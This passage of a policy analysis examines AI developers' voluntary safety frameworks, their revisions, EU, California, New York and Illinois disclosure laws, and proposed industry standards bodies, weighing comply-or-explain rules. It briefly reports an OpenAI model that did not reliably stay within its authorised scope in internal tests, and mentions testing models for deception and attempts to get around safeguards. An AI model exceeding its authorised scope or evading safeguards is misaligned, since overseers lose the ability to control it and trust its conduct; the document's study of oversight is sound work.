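A company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could therefore write much better policies by copying each other's provisions, although nobody has shown that a provision that suits one company would work at another.

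Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House indicators met (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, but the scores in the second are less than half as high. This is partly because a company could earn a full White House point for one published step, while a framework needed detailed and firm provisions to score well. Companies and their critics could therefore each cite an accurate score that supports their case.

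### Conduct

Neither study measures how safely a company behaves. A developer may take precautions that it never publishes, or publish a strong policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Their method could not have detected this because they scored only the text of the frameworks.

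Reading a company's documents also gives the reader no power over it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary commitments the mechanism that in practice governs the most capable AI systems. He judges whether such an arrangement holds anyone accountable by asking whether outsiders can observe the conduct, whether a competent body can demand a justification, and whether that body can impose consequences. Researchers who score companies help outsiders observe their conduct. A comply-or-explain rule would add a duty to justify, but it would not supply the consequences.

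### Rewriting a commitment instead of departing from it

A company that writes its own safety policy can change the policy instead of departing from it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may" do so.

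The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released after the draft and a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. If an outside body had set those thresholds, xAI would have had to explain what it had done when a model crossed them.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It had said it would update its safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing, but now says it may do so if it considers this necessary. It also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of research, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI development.

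Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that a company may change its public text without changing its practice, or may have learned that an earlier promise was a poor one. Both companies had agreed in Seoul to publish their reasons for changing their approach, which would have helped readers tell whether a company was correcting a poor promise or weakening a good one.

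Anthropic has explained its shortfalls more fully. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review that lists four ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic said that the extra time had improved the late evaluations and that the risk was minimal in all four cases.

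This is very close to the statement that a comply-or-explain rule would require. But Anthropic's new policy also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. An outside standards body might have agreed that three months led to rushed tests, but in this case the company that had just missed the deadline made the decision.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when Version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped what *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

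Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will, for instance, keep its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights now appears only among the industry recommendations.

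The new policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic added two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the company believes their benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover some models it uses internally but has not released. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for improving safety, though the company says these goals are not hard commitments.

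The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also says that governments have been slow to act, and that a company acting alone might find some of the higher requirements impossible to meet. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

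Williams and Freund describe another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A comply-or-explain rule can create the same incentive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund share the worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also regret losing the signal that a pause would send, since pausing would persuade governments of the danger far better than publishing a worrying report and releasing the model anyway.

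Williams and Freund nevertheless became more favourable to the revision after studying it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy had let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the pledge was never as firm as many readers thought. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They would rather the company be honest about its constraints than retain a promise it would break under pressure.

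The collective action problem is real, but it is an awkward reason for a standards body to accept because every developer can cite its competitors, and each release justified this way strengthens the argument for the next developer. Anthropic's willingness to delay when its competitors also have strong safeguards partly addresses this difficulty. But the company says it will often lack the information to know whether they do, and an outside body that collected comparable disclosures from all developers could provide some of it.

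### Whether the revision was an explained departure

Anthropic published the old text, the new text, its reasons and the measures it was adding, and did so before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge. This explanation was very good by the standard of most in British annual reports. In the announcement, however, the company did not estimate how much more likely it had become to release a dangerous model, or set a date for reconsidering the pledge.

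The larger difference is that Anthropic amended its rule instead of departing from it. A British company that keeps the same chair for 15 years has to explain the departure every year, because the nine-year limit stays in the Code. Anthropic explained the end of its pledge once, and if it later releases a model that the old policy would have stopped, it will not be departing from the current policy.

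The Seoul commitments are still in place, and Anthropic cannot amend them on its own. As a signatory, it agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Version 3.0 arguably departs from this, since it allows Anthropic to go ahead in some cases where it judges the risk to be high. Under the Seoul text, a company can change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But the announcement does not mention Seoul, so a reader would not learn from it that the change also bears on a commitment Anthropic shares with 19 other companies.

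Version 3.0 also creates a comply-or-explain arrangement, in effect replacing a requirement on Anthropic with recommendations for the industry and a duty to explain how far Anthropic falls short of them. According to the announcement, Risk Reports will address any gaps between the company's safeguards and these recommendations. If Anthropic stops using a safeguard described in a report, it must "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations".

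The weakness is that Anthropic writes the recommendations, decides whether it has met them, and can revise them. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. An update in April 2026 also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request a review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic logs its changes, but anyone comparing two Risk Reports has to check whether the policy changed between them.

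### When a developer's own standard held

A voluntary standard can also lead a company to take costly measures. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It says it applied them even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that its policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers. This is the company's own account. Because it also says the cost was reasonable, the episode does not show what it would do if compliance were very expensive.

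In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A company that treated its safety tests as a formality would probably have released the model, so the decision is good evidence that a developer can find a serious fault in its own model and act on it.

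If the developer cancelled the release, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had applied its framework or decided the model was not fit to sell. This matters to a standards body because one company's good judgement does not commit other companies, or the same company under different managers, to act the same way.

Known cases may also be unrepresentative, because outsiders hear mainly about decisions that companies announce or journalists uncover. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may never tell anyone, and one that skips a test has even less reason to disclose it.

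### Twelve yardsticks

Developers have been fairly willing to adopt and publish safety policies, but each has written its own. When the Midas Project challenged Google over Deep Think, for example, it could appeal only to Google's own wording. The differences between frameworks also make it hard to see when a company has fallen behind ordinary good practice.

AI developers differ in how often they commit to evaluating their models. According to Stelling and colleagues, Naver specifies new evaluations every three months or when a model's performance increases sixfold, while Microsoft commits to repeating evaluations at least every six months. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain little or no commitment to a regular interval.

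A five-month gap between evaluations of a model for dangerous capabilities would violate Naver's policy but comply with Microsoft's, and most of the other companies have no rule to compare it with. Naver, which has the most demanding policy, would therefore be the only one with anything to explain. If a common standard recommended evaluations every three months, every company with such a gap would have to disclose it, and readers could compare their reasons.

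## Disclosure duties on AI developers that rest on law

The White House and Seoul commitments set no penalty for a company that broke them. The European Union and California now have laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage severe risks, and both can fine a developer that doesn't. Neither law is quite a comply-or-explain rule. A developer that rejects the EU's recommended practices has to show that it meets its legal duties in some other way, so honestly explaining why it rejected them is not enough. California lets each developer write its own safety framework and then requires the developer to follow it. This could give a private standard legal force, but only if the developer chose to include it in its framework.

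### Two ways to comply with the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, manage the risks and protect the models from attackers. It doesn't specify how long outside testers should have access to a model.

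The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more detailed. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter writes a framework for assessing risks and deciding which are acceptable, sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and then has to implement it. According to METR's guide to the European and American rules, the developer also sends the AI Office a report explaining why the systemic risks are acceptable before it puts a model on the European market.

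The Code also recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The 20-day recommendation imagined in the earlier examples therefore has a real counterpart in Europe. A signatory doesn't have to hire outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

A developer can also refuse to sign the Code. Article 55 then requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Under paragraph 95 of the Commission's guidelines, the developer should explain how its own measures meet its obligations under the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. The guidelines also state that the developer may receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about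 how it is complying.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding but show how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it. In practice, a developer that refused to explain itself would make the Commission more likely to use its legal powers to get the same information.

### How this differs from comply-or-explain

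In a gap analysis, a developer compares its conduct with a recommended practice and explains the difference, much as it would under a comply-or-explain rule, but it has to prove more. For example, a developer that has not signed the Code might give outside evaluators five days because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Publishing that reason would satisfy a private comply-or-explain standard, but the competitor's plans are irrelevant under the AI Act. The developer would have to show that five days, perhaps with more testers or deeper access to the model, were enough to evaluate it properly.

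Developers submit their reports through a confidential platform, so the public may never see a gap analysis. Even signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Customers and researchers therefore have to rely on the AI Office to object to a bad explanation.

Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry complained that the final Code left key questions unanswered. A developer that chooses its own methods cannot be sure beforehand that the Commission will find them adequate. This gives it a reason to sign the Code even if it has a better method, much as some British companies comply to avoid having to explain why they don't.

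### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed the thirteen independent experts who wrote the Code, so they were not a private standard-setting body. They wrote it after three rounds of consultation involving more than 1,400 people and organisations. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance. A private body can choose its own authors and publish a standard that governments dislike, but it cannot give developers this assurance.

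The Code also differs from a harmonised standard, which European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Such a standard would give developers a presumption of conformity. According to PYMNTS, signing the Code does not give them one, although the AI Office may take their adherence into account. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

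The EU used a code because harmonised standards take years to write. The experts finished the code in eleven months, according to interface, a European think tank. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* projects that the harmonised standards will arrive in August 2027 or later, and says developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until then. A private standard could serve a similar purpose while official standards are unfinished, but developers would have less reason to follow it if no regulator had said what they would gain by doing so.

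The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, through which it can influence how they read the Code. At the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the Office said that companies could rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Under such a clause, a company judges a model by how much risk it adds to that from models already available, so it can justify a release by pointing to a competitor's earlier one. A private standards body could write the same restriction, but a developer could disregard it and publish its reasons.

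### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It's unclear why the number is lower. The Commission notes that some signatures take time to appear, and signatories can withdraw at any time.

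Mistral AI signed the Code although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Code allows it to send a framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full, so signing does not necessarily mean that the company has become more open.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it and called the Code too restrictive. No Chinese company was on the list in August 2025.

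Little happened to signatories or non-signatories at first, because the Commission could not fine anyone for a year. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signatories had to report their measures to the AI Office. The public does not know whether Meta sent a gap analysis or whether the Commission found it adequate. The EU may therefore be testing how well developers justify departures from a safety code without outsiders learning the result.

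### The Commission's first use of its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the Act it can require a developer to supply documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Developers that ignore a request or answer it misleadingly face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

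The Commission sent its first requests within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety and security. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It is therefore uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

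According to the website of Nemko Digital, a certification company, the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and developers' responses to the evaluators' recommendations. Outsiders cannot get such facts from a product announcement. The Commission can fine a company for not answering, while Wang and colleagues could only give a silent company a zero.

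The Commission had not drawn any public conclusions by 11 October, when Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information. It has not named the companies, and a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The AI Office may have too few people to check the answers. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It has since begun adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also use whistleblower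 reports and complaints from businesses that build products on a developer's model.

Political pressure could also weaken enforcement. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. At about the same time, President Trump was threatening the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. A developer deciding how candidly to explain itself will probably care more about whether the Commission has ever fined anyone under the AI Act than about the maximum fine.

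### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which sets out their policy on catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially changed model, they must also publish a report on their risk assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework.

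A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The same clause of the Act also covers industry-consensus best practices. The Act doesn't name a standard the developer must adopt or require a reason for each one it leaves out. A statement such as "We review relevant standards and adopt those that suit our models" might well satisfy the Act.

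SB 53 has more force once a developer has made a specific promise. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

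In a case under SB 53, a judge would decide what a developer's framework required, even if the developer called its wording "ambiguous", as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the judge would rule after the model's release, and a company could reduce its risk of losing by making its promises vaguer.

Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and SB 53 left the audits out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order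 'Outrageous'* (2026).

SB 53 protects employees who report violations, and they are the most likely to know that an explanation is false. But the million-dollar penalty may be too small to deter a large developer. It is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover, and a delayed release could easily cost more.

Supporters of the law put more weight on the information it produces. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that trusts developers to design their own safety practices and lets government verify their claims. They see its main purpose as gathering evidence for later policy. A year after the law passed, they still treated the level of detail in frameworks as a choice for California to make. They also want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure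 it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' reports.

Detail matters for enforcement as well as for evidence. The Attorney General could easily show that a developer had broken a promise of 20 working days of outside testing, but would struggle to prove that the testing was not "appropriate".

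### How a private standard could enter the law through SB 53

Suppose a private body publishes an AI safety standard and a developer adds this to its framework:

> "We follow the standard's recommendations. If we depart materially from one, we will publish an explanation with the model's release report, covering all the items the standard requires."

The developer's comply-or-explain promise is now part of its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If it gives testers five days instead of 20 and publishes a full and honest explanation, it has kept the promise. If it gives no explanation, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If it claims that testers had 20 days, it has also made a false statement. The statute would compel disclosure against a standard written by a private body, roughly as the Stock Exchange's listing rules required companies to report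 on their compliance with the Cadbury Code.

Under such a promise, the wording of the standard would matter a good deal, because a judge could tell that an explanation had left out a required item, such as the effect on risk, but would have little basis for deciding whether a reason was "convincing".

The weak point is that SB 53 doesn't compel a developer to make the promise. A developer could promise less, or cite one dated edition of the standard so that later, stricter editions would not bind it. It could also remove the promise when it next revised its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the developer would have to explain the removal only once.

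The duty to describe how a framework incorporates outside standards might put some pressure on developers that would rather not mention this standard. If most of their competitors had adopted it, they would find it hard to describe their approach to industry-consensus practices without mentioning it. But the pressure would be weakest if most developers opposed something in the standard, since it could then hardly count as consensus. SB 53 is therefore more useful for making accepted standards enforceable than for getting developers to accept new ones.

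California could close this gap by amending its law to name the standard and require every large developer to report against it, as Britain did for accounting standards in 1989. Without the amendment, a standards body would have to persuade each developer separately.

A private standard could also be useful in Europe. A developer that had not signed the Code could follow the standard and cite it as part of its alternative means of compliance, with a gap analysis comparing the standard with the Code. The Commission would still decide whether this was adequate. If it accepted one developer's argument, other developers would probably make the same one.

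### New York, Illinois and Australia

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks. This would make it harder for developers to avoid enforceable promises by writing in generalities. Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, contains the first requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. From January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

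According to METR, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and release reports. It must also explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend corrections. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This requirement is the closest thing to a comply-or-explain rule in the three American laws, although the auditor rather than the developer writes the explanation. An auditor has less reason than the developer to hide a departure and can read the emails in which managers set the release date.

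If a framework contained the comply-or-explain promise imagined above, the auditor would have to check it. It could ask the testers how many days they had, compare their answer with the published explanation and report any difference. This would largely answer the objection about verification, at least for developers that made the promise.

The audit covers procedure, however, and the auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe, so a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean report. The first audits are also more than a year away. But OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. At least one leading developer has therefore found it practical to organise its disclosures around state law before the audits begin.

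Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models, and that a new regulator would enforce the rules. The government has not published a bill or decided which companies the law would cover, how the evaluations would work or how large the penalties would be.

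The announcement left out the idea most relevant to a disclosure rule, the "limited use protections" that a parliamentary committee had recommended. These would restrict how far regulators could use information against a developer that had volunteered it. The government has separately agreed to explore something similar for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. Such protection could make developers more willing to admit departures, because they would worry less about being penalised for doing so. It would need limits, or a developer could protect itself from penalties for a reckless release by admitting to it.

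| Regime | Author of the standard | Duty to explain | Reader | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and Article 55 | Experts appointed by the AI Office | Non-signatories must show how else they comply | AI Office, with some public summaries | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Each developer | Describe use of outside standards and justify changes to the framework | Public and state authorities | Attorney General, with no regular audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
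| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Each developer | Similar to California, with a more detailed framework | Public and state authorities | State authorities, with no regular audit | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Each developer | Auditor explains material deviations | Public (redacted report) and state authorities | Independent auditor and state authorities | Similar to California |
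| Australia (proposed) | Government, with frameworks by each developer | Publish a framework, with no announced duty to justify departures | Public and government | New regulator and independent evaluators | "Significant", but undecided |

The European law has larger penalties and lets the regulator demand more information, but it gives the public less to read. The American laws do more to make disclosures public, but they mostly let developers decide what to promise. A private standards body could therefore ask developers in Europe to publish the explanations they now send to Brussels in confidence, and in the United States it could give them specific recommendations to put in their frameworks.

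## The private standards bodies proposed for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that could write such recommendations, and others have published designs for one. The two most detailed designs, by Demis Hassabis and Mark Thomas, would eventually require developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model. Neither contains a comply-or-explain rule. The closest provision is a list of good practices that Hassabis thinks leading developers should be "encouraged to adopt". The list would become a comply-or-explain rule if developers also had to publish their reasons for not adopting the practices.

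### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The companies have said little else about the plan in public, and most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site.

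The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already holding talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They had not publicly confirmed a launch by early December.

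SAFA would have four main tasks, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information's report. The body would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group think it has too few resources.

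SAFA's work on voluntary commitments would matter most for a comply-or-explain rule. When OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous" after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, no outside body could settle what the wording required. SAFA could settle such questions before a release. But OpenAI would be one of its founders, so outsiders would have reason to doubt a ruling in the company's favour.

It's unclear who would govern SAFA. The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. According to 李's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the group had not yet approached some of the people on its lists or decided how membership would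 work. None of these accounts explains who would appoint the board or fund the body, though the three companies are the obvious source of money.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not explained what would happen to a member of their proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that ignored a standard. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. Nobody outside the working group can therefore tell whether SAFA's rules would be advisory, comply-or-explain or compulsory for members.

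The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but 李 reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. Some company representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

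Without that link, SAFA would resemble FINRA much less than the comparison suggests. Brokers must belong to FINRA, and the SEC can direct or veto what it does. SAFA would be closer to the Accounting Principles Board in 1962, when three large accounting firms announced they would not follow its standards.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026, when he ran Google DeepMind. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, according to The National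 (*King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of whether it was American or foreign or whether its developer published the weights. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It might also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first, and eventually keeping some of them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

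His proposal combines tests that would eventually become mandatory with recommendations that would remain advisory. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The recommendations cover good practices such as publishing model cards, vetting key staff and funding safety research, and a developer that ignored one would not have to say so.

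A comply-or-explain rule would fit between these two kinds of rule. Many of the good practices are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. People disagree, for example, about how much safety research is enough. A developer could still report what it spends on safety research and, if that is less than the recommended amount, explain why.

The wording on testing time would also have to change. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 the European Code of Practice recommends. But "up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release. A comply-or-explain rule needs a minimum, because otherwise nobody can tell when a developer has fallen short.

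Amodei wanted a stronger system, with a federal agency comparable to the aviation regulator that could block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The heads of two of the companies behind SAFA were therefore calling for compulsory testing only a few months before the companies planned a body with no government role. They were probably willing to go ahead without the government more because of what Washington would accept than because they believed voluntary standards were enough.

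### Supervised self-regulation

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published by Lawfare, gives the fullest account of how such a body might work. It proposes a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's oversight. Congress has used this arrangement for brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

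Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The supervising agency would control this threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. Thomas proposes building the agency around the CAISI staff who evaluate models and separating them from the part of the Commerce Department that writes voluntary standards.

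The organisation's rules would have the force of law once the agency had approved them. American courts don't allow a private body to make binding rules without government approval, so SAFA could not gain this power just by persuading every developer to join. A voluntary comply-or-explain standard avoids this problem because a developer accepts the duty to explain by agreeing to the standard.

Enforcement staff would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before any use, including internal use. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle it with the staff. If that failed, it could go through a formal hearing and then appeal to the organisation's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. The organisation would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the agency could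 suspend a model or fine the developer heavily.

These rules would be mandatory, but the design also allows for comply-or-explain. The organisation could let developers depart from a recommendation but require them to disclose and justify the departure. The British Companies Act 1989 treated accounting standards in the same way.

Thomas also suggests that developers appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the organisation to sign off on evaluations. The officers would sit on a committee that could warn the board about new risks. Thomas compares this to the support that actuaries and lawyers get from their professional bodies. Such support would put a head of evaluation in a much stronger position when signing a statement about a departure from the standard, since they could ask the organisation for advice and tell a chief executive that they might lose their licence for signing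 a false statement.

Thomas accepts that Congress could give a government agency most of the same advantages, but he thinks it is unlikely to do so. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and Congress does not pay civil servants that much. The need for legislation is also the main obstacle to his own plan. Until Congress acts, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers. The resulting body could send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. This interim body could adopt a comply-or-explain rule.

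### Audit boards and standards committees

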